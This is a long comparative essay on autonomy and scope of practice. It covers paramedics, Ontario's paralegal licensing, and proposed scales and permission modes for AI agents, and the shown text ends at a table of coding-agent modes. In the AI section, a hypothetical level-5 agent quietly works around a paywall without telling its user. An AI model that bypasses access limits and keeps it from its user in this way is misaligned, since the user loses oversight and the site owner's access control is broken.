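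Campaigning is part of the explanation. In Australia, paramedics spent a decade lobbying for registration. According to the Parliament of Victoria, a government member credited the ambulance union during the Victorian debate with a long fight for paramedic practitioners. The government had promised the reform before the 2022 election. The British evidence is weaker. The national ambulance dispute of 1989–90 strengthened the case for more training and for higher pay to match the added skills, but Ambulance CPD dates the paramedics' professional body, the British Paramedic Association, to 2000, when registration had either begun or was about to begin.

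University education probably mattered more for the later grants of authority than for the earlier ones. Britain registered paramedics long before it required them to have degrees. But both Britain and Victoria tied prescribing to postgraduate study and experience, which made it easier to argue that paramedics could safely do something that had belonged to doctors.

The causes don't separate neatly into steps, but I think shortage and non-emergency demand help explain when governments acted and which tasks they handed over. Campaigning and education help explain why paramedics received the authority in their own names, even though a longer list of standing orders might have met much of the need.

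### The Sheffield trial

The best evidence on patients comes from a trial in Sheffield, England, reported in *Effectiveness of paramedic practitioners in attending 999 calls from elderly people* (Mason, Knowles and colleagues, 2007). The trial tested a service for people aged 60 or over who had called an ambulance with a minor problem, such as a fall, a cut or a nosebleed. Seven experienced paramedics took a three-week course and then spent 45 days in supervised practice. They learned to examine patients more fully, stitch wounds, request X-rays and refer patients to other services. They could also give patients simple painkillers and antibiotics, but only under a protocol.

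The researchers randomly assigned 30 weeks to have the new service and 26 to go without it. In the weeks without it, an ordinary ambulance crew responded and usually took the patient to hospital. Randomising weeks made it easier to plan shifts and kept the new practitioners from influencing care in the comparison group. The trial included 3,018 patients between September 2003 and September 2004.

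| Outcome | Weeks with the practitioners | Weeks without them |
|---|---|---|
| Went to an emergency department within 28 days | 62.6% | 87.5% |
| Admitted to hospital within 28 days | 40.4% | 46.5% |
| Average time from call to end of care | 235 minutes | 278 minutes |
| "Very satisfied" with care | 85.5% | 73.8% |
| Unplanned use of emergency or hospital care after the first day | 21.3% | 17.6% |

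About one patient in four avoided the emergency department, but the last row shows that roughly one extra patient in 27 needed unplanned care later. Some of those patients may have had a problem that a hospital would have found on the first day. Still, these extra visits were far fewer than the visits avoided, and patients in the two groups reported similar health after 28 days.

The trial probably understated the effect of seeing a practitioner. Almost 30% of patients in the weeks with the service did not see one, often because all the practitioners were busy. The researchers rightly counted those patients in the group they had been randomly assigned to, since otherwise they might have compared easier cases with harder ones.

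Safety is less certain. In all, 142 patients died within 28 days, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The estimated risk of death was 13% lower with the practitioners, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 37% lower to 21% higher. The trial was too small to rule out the top of that range, which would mean about one extra death per 100 patients, although that is unlikely.

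The trial has other limits. The seven paramedics were chosen through open competition, so they were probably better than average, and they all worked in one city. They also helped to identify and recruit the patients. The satisfaction figures come from fewer than half of the participants, because the researchers did not survey most patients with cognitive impairment and many others did not reply. The paramedics worked from a short list of conditions, so the trial is good evidence for a limited scope of practice but weaker evidence for general autonomy.

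### Leaving patients at home

Another British trial tested a smaller change, in which paramedics used a protocol to refer people over 65 who had fallen but did not need hospital care to a community falls service. *A paramedic's role in reducing number of falls*, a systematic review, reports little difference in patients' later use of health care, apart from slightly fewer emergency calls. Paramedics made fewer referrals than the researchers had expected, which may explain the weak result. However, they left fewer patients at home without further care arranged, and the researchers concluded that ambulance services could introduce the referral option safely.

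In an American programme for older people, community paramedics treated or assessed patients at home and left them there in 78% of visits, according to *Reshaping healthcare delivery for elderly patients*. The patients they took to hospital were more likely to be admitted than those taken by ordinary ambulance crews. This suggests that the community paramedics were good at picking out the sicker ones, though the patients were not randomised. American paramedics also work under a medical director, so the programme is evidence only of what paramedics can do with a doctor in charge.

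### Paramedics in general practice

Hollingworth and colleagues compared patients who saw a paramedic at 25 English general practices with patients who saw a GP at nine practices. They recruited 715 patients in 2022 and 2023, and 489 completed a second questionnaire after 30 days. Over that period, health and wellbeing changed by about the same amount in both groups.

Patients at the practices with paramedics had less confidence in their care, with a median score of 4.0 out of 5 against 4.5. They were also more likely to report problems communicating with staff, at 17% against 8%. The questions were too broad to show whether the paramedics were responsible. The confidence score covered the doctors and nurses patients usually saw, and the communication question covered the previous 12 months. The practices with paramedics were also almost twice as large, and patients may find large practices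 more impersonal whoever treats them.

Hiring paramedics seemed to free up GPs' time. Patients in the paramedic group averaged 1.25 GP consultations over the 30 days, compared with 1.73 in the GP group, but they saw other staff more often. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that care cost the NHS £12 more per patient in the paramedic group. The confidence interval ran from £161 less to £184 more, so the study doesn't show which was cheaper. It was also too small to show whether paramedics miss rare but serious illnesses more often than GPs do, which is probably the main worry about using them this way.

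### Paramedics as prescribers

The evidence on prescribing is even more limited. Stenner and colleagues interviewed 18 paramedics in 2019. Seven were already prescribing, and 11 had qualified but were waiting for the register to show it. Fifteen said prescribing saved the time they had spent finding someone else to sign for a patient's medicine. All of them felt adequately prepared. However, the participants were enthusiasts who had answered notices on social media, and the researchers did not check their prescriptions for errors.

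Their complaints are more informative, because they had less reason to exaggerate them. Eleven described pressure to prescribe beyond their scope of practice. Colleagues sometimes asked them to sign repeat prescriptions, or to prescribe for patients they had never assessed. A scope of practice can therefore widen without any decision by a licensing body, if busy colleagues keep asking and the practitioner finds it hard to refuse. Several also worried about prescribing alone, even though they no longer needed a doctor's permission. One said that the power was meant for paramedics in teams with other professionals and was "not for the ambulance services".

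Stevens, Mansel and Cutter (2024) wrote in *Comparing independent prescribing to patient group direction use* that few paramedics had taken up prescribing and that researchers still lacked numerical comparisons between those who prescribed and those who did not.

### Which grants followed evidence

Britain's national training scheme followed the York study. The study estimated lives saved and was not a trial, but it gave the government a reason to act.

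The arguments for registering paramedics were mainly about accountability and professional status. Townsend noted that paramedics themselves had published relatively little about what effect they expected registration to have. That effect would also be hard to test, because Australia began registering paramedics in every state on the same day, which left no comparison group.

The wider roles mostly came before the evidence. In 2003 the NHS set up 17 pilot sites for practitioners with extended skills, when the Sheffield trial was just starting to recruit patients. As late as 2007, Mason and colleagues wrote that evidence on the safety, effectiveness and cost of such changes was lacking. General practices were already hiring paramedics when *Understanding paramedic work in general practice in the UK* (Stott, Goodenough and colleagues, 2024) reported that little was known about how different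 ways of using them affected the results. Hollingworth and colleagues published their comparison in 2025.

Britain also allowed paramedics to prescribe before the research was done. The government did have experience of prescribing by nurses and pharmacists, and could reasonably expect similar benefits. Victoria could draw on the Sheffield trial, which covered some of the same conditions, such as wounds, but the Sheffield paramedics handed out a few medicines under a protocol rather than prescribing. New Zealand announced its reform before it had settled the list of medicines or set up the training. In September 2026 it approved 232 medicines, including treatments for infections, asthma, diabetes and high blood pressure, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *More than 200 medicines approved for paramedics to prescribe* (2026).

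Nobody can study paramedic prescribers until some paramedics are allowed to prescribe, so governments have a fair excuse for extending some powers before there is evidence for them, but they can start with a small trial. In Sheffield, seven paramedics received new powers for a short list of conditions, and the ambulance service ran the scheme in some weeks and not others so that researchers could compare them. Britain could have introduced prescribing in a few areas first and compared them with the rest, but it opened the training to advanced paramedics across the country.

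## How Ontario licenses paralegals

Ontario's paralegals worked independently before they were licensed, whereas paramedics began under doctors' supervision and took decades to leave it. Until the province began licensing paralegals in 2007, they ran their own businesses and appeared in court with no required training or insurance, and no official body could discipline them. Licensing added controls, and the hard part was deciding what work paralegals should be allowed to do.

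### Agents before 2007

Ontario's legislature had created much of the paralegal work without planning to. Its laws on small claims, traffic offences and tribunals let people appoint an "agent" to speak for them, and the federal Criminal Code did the same for less serious charges. An agent could be a relative or a stranger who charged a fee. In the 1980s the Law Society, which governs Ontario's lawyers, prosecuted a former police officer, Brian Lawrie, for defending drivers in traffic cases. The Law Society lost at trial and again in the Court of Appeal in 1987. By 2000 the province had about 4,000 paralegals, according to *The Cory Report and the Regulation of Paralegals in Ontario* (Drent, 2000), a briefing paper for the legislature.

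Clients had little protection. They had nowhere to complain about a paralegal, so a dissatisfied client had to sue. One client who sued after losing a workers' compensation appeal won $7,280. Many people didn't know about the risk. In a 1998 poll, a third of respondents could not name any difference between lawyers and paralegals, and more than three in ten thought the same rules covered both.

The courts had been asking for legislation since the Lawrie case, and their strongest complaint came in the Ontario Court of Appeal's *R. v. Romanowicz* (1999). An agent had defended Jerzy Romanowicz, who was convicted of failing to stop at the scene of an accident. Romanowicz appealed, arguing that the judge should not have let the agent appear and that the agent was incompetent. The court dismissed his appeal. It held that the Criminal Code allowed paid agents, and that a defendant who chose one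 had no constitutional right to competent representation but kept the right to a fair trial. A judge should make sure the defendant understood the choice, and could exclude an agent who threatened the integrity of the proceedings, but did not have to test every agent's competence.

The judges were unhappy with the position they had described. They pointed out that a person needed a licence to sell t-shirts on the sidewalk but not to defend a client facing 18 months in prison. They also thought screening agents case by case was unlikely to prevent miscarriages of justice. A trial judge usually sees an agent's mistakes only as they happen, and removing the agent mid-trial often means starting again.

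### The Cory report and the 2006 Act

The government asked Peter Cory, a retired Supreme Court of Canada judge, for a plan. In May 2000 he recommended a two-year college course, an examination, three months of mentoring and compulsory insurance. He would have let paralegals write simple wills, file papers in uncontested divorces and act for people selling a home with no more than one mortgage. In criminal cases, he would have limited them to minor charges that did not carry a prison term.

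The Law Society objected to much of this, including the wills and divorces. The Ontario branch of the Canadian Bar Association wrote to its 14,000 members urging them to lobby against the report. Cory had expected some of this hostility. He thought lawyers' organisations disliked paralegals too much for the Law Society to govern them, and he proposed a separate governing body with four paralegals, four members of the public, four ministry representatives, two Law Society nominees and an independent chair.

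The legislature passed the Access to Justice Act on 19 October 2006 and gave the job to the Law Society after all. The Ontario Ministry of the Attorney General (2006) stressed, when it announced the first paralegal members of a new Law Society committee, that paralegals would for the first time in Canada have to train and carry liability insurance. Some lawyers disliked the arrangement as much as Cory did, but for different reasons. Aaron, a real estate lawyer who sat on the Law Society's board, wrote that many lawyers and paralegals had scorned the idea, and that letting paralegals do lawyers' work did not serve the public.

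### The P1 licence

The ordinary paralegal licence is called P1. An applicant needs a diploma from an accredited college, a pass in the Law Society's examination and good character. Bornmann (2023), in *Strengthening the Paralegal Competence Framework*, a Law Society report, sets out the minimum course:

- 590 hours of compulsory classes, such as evidence, small claims procedure, landlord and tenant law, ethics and running a small business
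- 120 hours of further classes
- 120 hours in a work placement, under a lawyer or paralegal who supervises no more than two students at a time

A placement of 120 hours is about three weeks of full-time work. After that, a new paralegal can open an office and take clients alone, without the three months of mentoring that Cory wanted. About 100 newly licensed paralegals go straight into solo practice each year. Many graduates told the Law Society that they did not feel ready to practise alone and had seen too little of real workplaces. The Law Society responded by planning longer placements and a compulsory course for first-time sole practitioners.

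The colleges are another weak point. The Law Society audits each one at least once in its first three years and every five years after that. At a small minority of the 29 colleges, auditors kept finding the same problems, including inexperienced coordinators and unqualified teachers. The Law Society also proposed to publish each college's examination results. Colleges objected that this could harm licensed paralegals who had attended a college with a low pass rate, according to Law Times' *Law Society of Ontario report calls for paralegal exam results*. The objection has some merit, but if the results aren't published, a student can pay for a course without knowing that most of its graduates fail the examination.

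Under Ontario's *Law Society Act* (1990), the Law Society must give a licence to anyone who meets the requirements, and can refuse one only after a tribunal hearing. The Law Society also sets the rules of conduct, investigates complaints and runs a fund that compensates clients of dishonest licensees. If it thinks a paralegal has broken the rules, it takes the case to the Law Society Tribunal, whose decisions the paralegal can appeal to a court. Suspensions and revocations appear on a public register. *LSO adds findings of guilt, practice of regulated professions* (So, 2026) reports that the Law Society began adding findings of guilt to its public directory of lawyers and paralegals on 1 September 2026.

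Most of this review happens after the fact. Nobody reads a paralegal's file before a hearing, and a complaint usually comes after the client has lost. *LSO tribunal's 2025 annual report highlights decisions made on licensing exam cheating* (So, 2026) reports that the number of conduct cases before the tribunal, which also hears cases against lawyers, rose considerably in 2025. The increase could mean worse conduct or better enforcement.

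An American paramedic has to satisfy a school, an examiner, a state and a medical director. In Ontario, the Law Society approves the paralegal's school, sets the examination and grants the licence. A self-employed paralegal has no equivalent of the medical director.

### Three limits on the work

The Law Society sets paralegals' scope of practice in By-Law 4, so it can change the scope without going back to the legislature. Riverview Legal Group's *Paralegal Scope of Practice* reproduces the main text as it stood in 2020, before the Law Society added family law. That version limits paralegals in three ways.

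Ontario first limits which courts and tribunals paralegals may appear in. They may appear in Small Claims Court, in the Ontario Court of Justice for provincial offences such as speeding, in criminal court for certain less serious charges, and before federal and provincial tribunals. They may also handle disputes over the benefits that insurers owe people hurt in car accidents.

The by-law also limits which cases a paralegal may take within a court or tribunal. In a summary conviction court, which handles less serious criminal charges, a paralegal may defend some charges but not others. In accident benefit disputes, a paralegal may not act for someone who appears to have a catastrophic impairment.

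Finally, the by-law lists what paralegals may do. They may advise and represent clients, negotiate, and draft documents, but only in connection with a case in one of the permitted forums. The case need not have started, so a paralegal can write a demand letter before a client sues. Because the work must relate to such a case, paralegals can't do most of the work lawyers do outside court, such as drafting business contracts and wills.

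Within these limits, a paralegal does not need a lawyer's approval or supervision. She decides what to argue and when to settle, and she charges the client directly. Ontario's Act requires the Law Society to hold her to the same standard of competence as a lawyer providing the same service. If she goes outside the limits, she commits the same offence as someone who practises without a licence and can be fined up to $25,000 the first time and up to $50,000 after that. She must also state the limits of her licence when she advertises.

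Criminal courts do not guarantee a paralegal's clients the standard of representation expected of a lawyer. Law Times' *Ontario Criminal*, a digest of cases, describes a man whom a licensed paralegal had defended on charges of assaulting his wife. The trial judge repeatedly criticised the paralegal's work. On appeal, the man argued that because the Law Society now regulated paralegals, he was entitled to a lawyer's standard of representation, or at least to a higher standard than the old test for agents. He lost. The Law Society can therefore discipline a paralegal for work that falls below a lawyer's standard, while the client's conviction stands.

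According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Canadian Regulatory Frameworks*, the Law Society based the limits on what independent paralegals did before licensing. The limits did not come from a study of which legal tasks are risky. This explains why a paralegal can defend a client who may go to prison, which Cory would not have allowed, but cannot write a simple will, which he thought was safe.

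The licence requirement also has many exceptions. A friend or neighbour may do the same work unpaid up to three times a year, and an unpaid relative may do it without that limit. Trade unions and legal aid clinics also have exemptions.

### One client, several problems

Suppose a woman in Toronto separates from her husband, and he stops paying the rent. The landlord asks the Landlord and Tenant Board, a provincial tribunal, to evict her, and she hires a paralegal.

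| What she needs | Can the paralegal do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on the eviction and someone to speak for her at the Board | Yes | The Board is a permitted forum |
| A repayment agreement with the landlord | Yes | It would settle the eviction case |
| An appeal to the Divisional Court if she loses | No | That court is not on the list |
| A first order for child support | No | Even the family law authorisation does not cover it |
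| A later change to the child support order | Only with the family law authorisation, and only in simple cases | It depends on the husband's income |
| A new will | No | It has no connection with a permitted case |

A paralegal can agree to handle only part of a client's legal matter, such as an eviction. The Law Society of Ontario's *Complete Paralegal Rules of Conduct* calls this agreement a "limited scope retainer".

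But how much the woman can offer the landlord each month depends on how much child support she will get, and when. The paralegal can negotiate the repayments but cannot advise her on the support. If the client guesses too high, she may agree to payments she can't make and face eviction again. A careful paralegal would send her to a family lawyer before she signs anything, but she may not be able to afford one. The paralegal also has to notice that the support question matters. An Ontario paramedic can phone the base hospital when a case goes beyond her directives, but a self-employed paralegal has no lawyer on call unless she arranges for one.

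### The people already at work

When licensing began, the Law Society gave long-time practitioners six months to apply, from 1 May to 31 October 2007. According to *Paralegal regulation in Ontario* (2016), a set of presentation slides, these applicants had to pass the examination but did not need any particular education. Cory had also wanted to excuse experienced paralegals from the course, but he would have required them to show competence in every area open to paralegals.

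According to Conway Litigation, 2,171 people signed up for the first examinations, and the Law Society had licensed nearly 2,300 paralegals by the end of 2008, including some from outside that first group. The total later passed 6,000.

The early figure is well below the 4,000 paralegals that Drent reported in 2000. Some of the missing paralegals may have retired, worked under an exemption or done work that the new rules reserved for lawyers. The older number may also have been a rough estimate. But licensing may at first have reduced the number of people offering help, although the government had promoted it as a way to improve access to justice. *What Are We Waiting For?* (Trabucco, 2018) argues that regulation increased access by giving the public more choice of competent and affordable help. Many of those helpers were already working before 2007, so a count of licensed paralegals can't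 show how many clients would otherwise have gone without help. The gain in protection is easier to see, since clients were now covered by insurance and had somewhere to complain.

The Act required a review after five years, and the attorney general appointed David Morris to carry it out. In *Report of Appointee's Five-Year Review of Paralegal Regulation in Ontario* (2012), Morris was positive about the new system overall but had doubts about training. He recommended that the Law Society re-examine the course and the examination, starting with what a newly licensed paralegal needs to know to practise alone. He also suggested that it consider sub-classes of licence, which would let paralegals enter specialised fields after more training.

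In its own review that June, the Law Society had judged its regulation of paralegals a success. Paralegal Marshall Yarmus said in Law Times' *LSUC touts success of paralegal regulation* that this was "far removed" from the truth and that the Law Society had not asked the tough questions. Morris's doubts about training, at least, held up. More than ten years later, Bornmann's report found that new paralegals still worried about practising alone.

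### When the maximum sentences rose

In 2019 a change in federal law nearly ended paralegals' criminal work. After *Romanowicz*, Parliament had barred agents, including paralegals, from defending most people who faced more than six months in prison. According to *New Measures to Cover Gap in Agent Representation*, the Law Society based the scope of their criminal work on that rule, so paralegals took ordinary summary charges but not those with an 18-month maximum. Parliament then raised the usual maximum for summary offences to two years less a day. This would have put most of the charges that paralegals defended above the six-month limit, even though the offences themselves had not changed.

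Parliament allowed the provinces to authorise agents to appear on charges above the sentence limit. The Law Society used this exception when it rewrote By-Law 4 to let paralegals continue to appear on any offence that was open to agents immediately before the amendments took effect. It also named four driving offences: dangerous driving, failing to stop after an accident, fleeing the police and driving while prohibited. An earlier reform had raised the maximum sentences for these four, so the cut-off date alone would have excluded them. One of them is the modern version of the charge against Romanowicz.

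The new by-law was a sensible fix, because without it clients would have lost their representatives mid-case. But the old six-month limit had been a rough way of keeping the most serious cases away from people with less training. Now a paralegal with the same training could defend a client who faced up to four times as long in prison. Judges might rarely impose the longer sentences for minor offences, but if they do, the work has become riskier for clients without any new test for paralegals.

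### The family law licence

The scope of practice can grow slowly when paralegals seek new kinds of work, as in family law. Cory recommended in 2000 that paralegals be allowed to handle uncontested divorces, but the Law Society left these out of the scope in 2007. Some years later, it announced a review of the scope that took Cory's list as the starting point, and Law Times reported that family lawyers were concerned.

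More than 57% of people in Ontario's family courts had no lawyer in 2014–15, according to Health News For South West's *Province Seeking Feedback To Make Family Legal Services More Accessible* (2016). In February 2016 the province and the Law Society asked Annemarie Bonkalo, a former chief justice of the Ontario Court of Justice, to study the problem. Her 2017 report recommended a special licence that would let trained paralegals handle custody, access, simple child support, restraining orders and divorces without property. She proposed leaving complicated financial disputes and child protection to lawyers.

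The Law Society approved a family licence on 1 December 2022. Jerome (2022), in *Family Legal Services Provider licence ‘good first step,’ assists A2J*, describes it as the first expansion of paralegal regulation in 15 years. Its scope was narrower than Bonkalo's. According to Lomazzo (2024), in *Family Legal Services Provider program starting January 2025*, it covered joint and uncontested divorces with no dispute over property or related matters, help navigating the court process, and some requests to change child support. Paralegals could not argue about where a child should live.

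*Evolution of Family Legal Services Provider* (Benmor, 2022) puts the training at 260 hours. On 31 October 2024, the Law Society passed the by-law changes, which added the new power to the P1 licence. *LSO approves bylaw, rule changes to implement family legal services provider initiative* (Burns, 2024) explains that students would take a course with a placement and then an in-person assessment. Only Fanshawe College offered the course, which was due to start in January 2025, almost nine years after the Bonkalo review began.

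Townsend (2024), in *Paralegals, family law service providers and access to justice*, argued that the permitted services were too limited to help most people who represent themselves. This seems right about the hardest cases, since a parent fighting over custody needs an advocate and the new authorisation did not provide one. Couples who agree on everything can often complete the divorce forms without help. The child support work is more useful, but the paralegal can act only when support depends on the ordinary employment income on the other parent's tax return. This excludes cases where that parent is self-employed and their real income is harder to establish.

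In October 2026 Fanshawe told the Law Society that it would stop offering the course once its current students finish. The Law Society said the decision reflected the college's own plans, not the merits of the scheme (Carolino, 2026, *Fanshawe College to stop offering Family Legal Services Provider program*). Current students can still qualify, and the Law Society says it remains committed to family law services by paralegals and is considering how to continue them. For now the by-law still provides for the authorisation, but newcomers have no course that leads to it. Victoria's paramedic practitioners similarly depended on an employer for training, so they needed more than legal permission to work within a wider scope.

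### Lawyers deciding what their competitors may do

The Law Society's board members are called benchers. Ontario's Act provides for 40 elected lawyers, five elected paralegals and eight government-appointed members of the public. Lawyers hold about three-quarters of these 53 seats, and they answer to voters who may lose work if paralegals' scope of practice grows. Some former officers also sit on the board, mostly without a vote. A committee on paralegals is more balanced, with five paralegals, five lawyers and three members of the public, but it only advises the full board on scope.

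A columnist with nearly ten years' experience at the Law Society examines this conflict in Slaw's *Mired in Conflict?* (2020). He accepts that a profession can reasonably set its own training and conduct rules, because it knows the work, but considers deciding who may compete with it a different matter. He doesn't accuse the benchers of bad faith, but points out that people may not notice when self-interest has affected their judgement. Paralegals who lose a decision about their scope will have good reason to doubt it, even when it was right.

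He thinks a separate paralegal regulator would not solve the problem, because paralegals have their own interest in a wider scope and tend to resist newcomers, such as people who would only fill in forms, or technology-based services sold directly to the public. He suggests giving decisions about scope to an independent body, or appointing more benchers from outside the profession, while leaving responsibility for discipline and competence unchanged. Trabucco cites a stricter test from Canada's Competition Bureau, which has said that law societies should not stop others from doing legal work unless there is compelling evidence of harm to the public.

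The best evidence that lawyers vote in their own interest comes from British Columbia. In 2018, the province's legislature passed a law that would have let its law society license paralegals. That December, lawyers at the society's annual meeting voted 861 to 297 for a motion that opposed licensing them in family law. The lawyers may have sincerely believed that licensing would hurt clients, but they also stood to lose fees.

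Ontario's record is mixed. The Law Society protected paralegals' criminal work promptly in 2019, which a body intent on suppressing competitors would hardly have done. It took far longer to open family law, and then opened less of it than Bonkalo recommended. Some of the delay has an innocent explanation, because family law was a new field that needed a new course, while the criminal change only preserved existing work. I think the conflict of interest probably did narrow the scope of family work, given how strongly family lawyers had objected, but ordinary caution about children's welfare could have had the same result. The Act does weigh against a narrow scope, because it makes the Law Society responsible for access to justice and requires restrictions to be proportionate.

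### Washington State's legal technicians

In Washington State the Supreme Court, rather than a board of elected lawyers, decides who may practise law. In 2012, despite opposition from the state bar's governors, it created the limited license legal technician, who could help clients with family law without a lawyer's supervision. The first technicians qualified in 2015. They could give advice and prepare documents, but they could not negotiate for clients or speak for them in court. The Supreme Court relaxed some of these limits in 2019.

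Washington's requirements for newcomers were much stricter than Ontario's. Besides courses and examinations, candidates originally needed 3,000 hours of experience under a lawyer, 25 times the minimum placement for an Ontario paralegal. By 2020 the state had fewer than 50 technicians. That June, a majority of the court voted to close the programme to new entrants and refused a request to extend it to other areas of law. People already in training got time to finish, and qualified technicians could keep practising.

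The majority cited the cost of running the programme and the small number of people interested in it. Critics in the state bar, which ran the programme, had also complained about the cost, because lawyers' fees covered what the technicians' fees did not. They argued that a programme that reached so few clients after eight years was a poor use of money that could have paid for legal aid.

Supporters of the program, including Justice Barbara Madsen, who voted against closing it, thought the court had acted too suddenly. They argued that a new profession needs time to grow, and that more practice areas and lighter entry requirements would have attracted more people. The majority did not say that technicians had harmed clients.

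Both sides were partly right about the numbers. An examination and a disciplinary system are expensive to set up, even for 50 people. Ontario spread those costs over more than 2,000 paralegals almost at once because they were already in business when licensing began, while Washington had to persuade people to train for years for an occupation that did not yet exist. But the court itself had set the long apprenticeship and the single field of practice, so the low numbers are weak evidence that clients did not want the service. Ontario's family law authorisation has a similar problem, with its narrow scope and single college, but thousands of other paralegals already pay for the licensing system it relies on.

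## How the autonomy of AI agents is tiered

The companies that build and use AI agents decide, together with their users, how much an agent may do without a person's approval. No licensing body makes this decision, outside a few experiments such as Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals. Researchers have proposed scales for ranking an agent's autonomy, and two of these scales can rank the same agent quite differently.

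### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which designers let an agent operate without its user's involvement. Their scale has five levels, each named after the role left to the user. They illustrate it with a user who asks an agent for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents.

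| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but seeks the user's views, and the user can comment or pause it |
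| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read the log or switch it off |

Suppose the agent finds a useful article behind a paywall. At level 2 it tells the user, who decides whether to get access. At level 4 it asks for a password if there is a login screen, and otherwise skips the article. At level 5 it works around the problem without telling anyone, although the log would show what it did.

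Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, because the agent has the same model, tools and request at every level. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. They also separate autonomy from "agency", which depends on what an agent can do. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

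Licensing bodies already distinguish between what people are able to do and what they are allowed to do. A trainee paramedic, for example, may not yet use every skill she has learned. The argument for separating an AI agent's autonomy from its capability is strongest as a reason to hold a capable agent back. A developer can also let a weak agent run alone, but it will often fail, so capability still limits how much autonomy is useful.

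The test that Feng and colleagues propose mixes an agent's capability with its autonomy. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, and rates it level 5 if it reaches the pass mark. If it fails, a helper gives approvals, then advice, and then more hands-on assistance until it passes. A developer who improved only the model might therefore see the agent's level rise.

Feng and colleagues don't treat level 5 as the goal. They think its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because small errors can build up when nobody intervenes. They make exceptions for closed test environments and for tasks so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

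### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also proposes an "autonomy certificate", a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. It would cover one combination of model, instructions and tools in one environment. An outside body would issue it, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute or METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

The developer would give this outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The body would run its own private tests. If the agent failed, the developer could revise it and apply again. Other developers, and even other agents, could read the certificate before working with the agent. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or moving it to a new environment, although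 minor updates could go through a faster check.

A paramedic's examiner checks that the paramedic can do the work, whereas the body certifying an AI agent would check that the agent does not act more independently than its developer says. An agent that often gave bad advice could still pass if it consulted the user when it was supposed to. The proposal also doesn't make it illegal to run an uncertified agent, so it is closer to voluntary certification than to a licence.

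A low autonomy level does not always mean low risk, as Feng and colleagues point out. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself and another needs a user to click "approve" first. The second agent has a lower level, but the two are about equally risky if the user always approves.

### A clinical scale for each action

A medical AI system may summarise a patient's record, suggest a drug and prepare the order for it, and a hospital may want to give it a different amount of freedom for each. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, therefore grade each combination of a task and an action in the setting where staff use it. They propose five grades:

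- **A0, informational support**
- **A1, advisory decision support**
- **A2, human-confirmed execution**, in which the system prepares an action and a person authorises it for that case
- **A3, bounded delegated action**, in which the system acts within limits and nobody authorises each case
- **A4, adaptive autonomous management**

Between A1 and A2, the agent moves from giving advice to preparing orders that need only a doctor's signature. Unlike ignoring advice, signing an order without reading it results in treatment. Liu and Liu therefore require the authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. At A3 the agent no longer needs that authorisation, much as a paramedic working under a standing order no longer needs to phone a doctor.

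Liu and Liu would record what a system may do, and under what conditions, in an "automation scope of practice". An "autonomy safety case" would base that authority on evidence from where the system is used. If the conditions no longer held, the system would lose some or all of its authority. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right grade for some tasks.

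A few months earlier, two of the same researchers had helped describe an automation scope of practice in more detail. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts clinical tasks into four tiers. Tier 0 contains decisions that doctors may not hand over, such as a final diagnosis or a chemotherapy dose. Tier 1 covers drafting and summarising. Tier 2 covers analysis that a clinician must accept, change or reject, such as a drug interaction warning. In tier 3, the system may start routine steps by itself, such as scheduling a follow-up visit, under preset rules and with later review.

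A task moves to a stricter tier if the patient is unstable, the data are incomplete or a mistake would be hard to reverse. The American template for ambulance workers officially rejects this flexibility. Such flexibility seems better suited to software, which can check for missing data every time, but someone still has to decide which conditions the software should check.

Both papers are proposals and present no evidence that their schemes make care safer. Liu and Liu say independent researchers still need to test whether different people would give the same task the same grade.

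### One agent on both scales

Suppose a clinic uses one agent to help look after patients with an underactive thyroid, who take a daily hormone tablet and need regular blood tests. The table applies both sets of definitions to five of the agent's tasks.

| Task | Nearest user role | Clinical grade |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises every new blood result overnight | Observer (level 5) | A0 |
| Suggests why a patient is tired and asks for the doctor's views | Consultant (level 3) | A1 |
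| Prepares a repeat prescription for the doctor to sign | Approver (level 4) | A2 |
| Books the next blood test under the clinic's written rule | Observer (level 5) | A3 |
| Adjusts the dose by itself as new results arrive | Observer (level 5) | A4 |

Feng and colleagues set user-role levels by how much the user still has to do, while Liu and Liu's clinical grades start from whether the system can carry out an action and who authorises it. The overnight summaries have the lowest clinical grade but the highest user-role level, because nobody takes part in producing them. Summarising a result and changing a dose both belong at user-role level 5. Feng and colleagues would attribute the difference between these tasks to agency, which their levels do not measure.

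A single autonomy certificate would have to rate this agent at level 5, even though a doctor signs every prescription. The clinical grades are more useful to the clinic, which could accept the agent's summaries and bookings but forbid it to adjust doses. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* supports this approach. It notes that autonomy may vary within a single system and that a highly capable system has little authority if a clinician must approve its actions.

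Grading each action is harder for a general-purpose agent. The thyroid agent has a short list of tasks, but a coding agent may write a command that nobody has seen before. Its developer can't grade every command in advance and has to rely on broader categories, or on a check when the agent issues the command.

### The settings on coding agents

Coding agents read and edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Two of the main ones are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the main settings for Claude Code.

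| Mode | What the agent can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files and do other things that change nothing |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the project folder |
| Plan | Investigate and write a plan, but not edit the project until the user approves it |
| Auto | Most things, with a second AI model checking the riskier ones |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, without a check |

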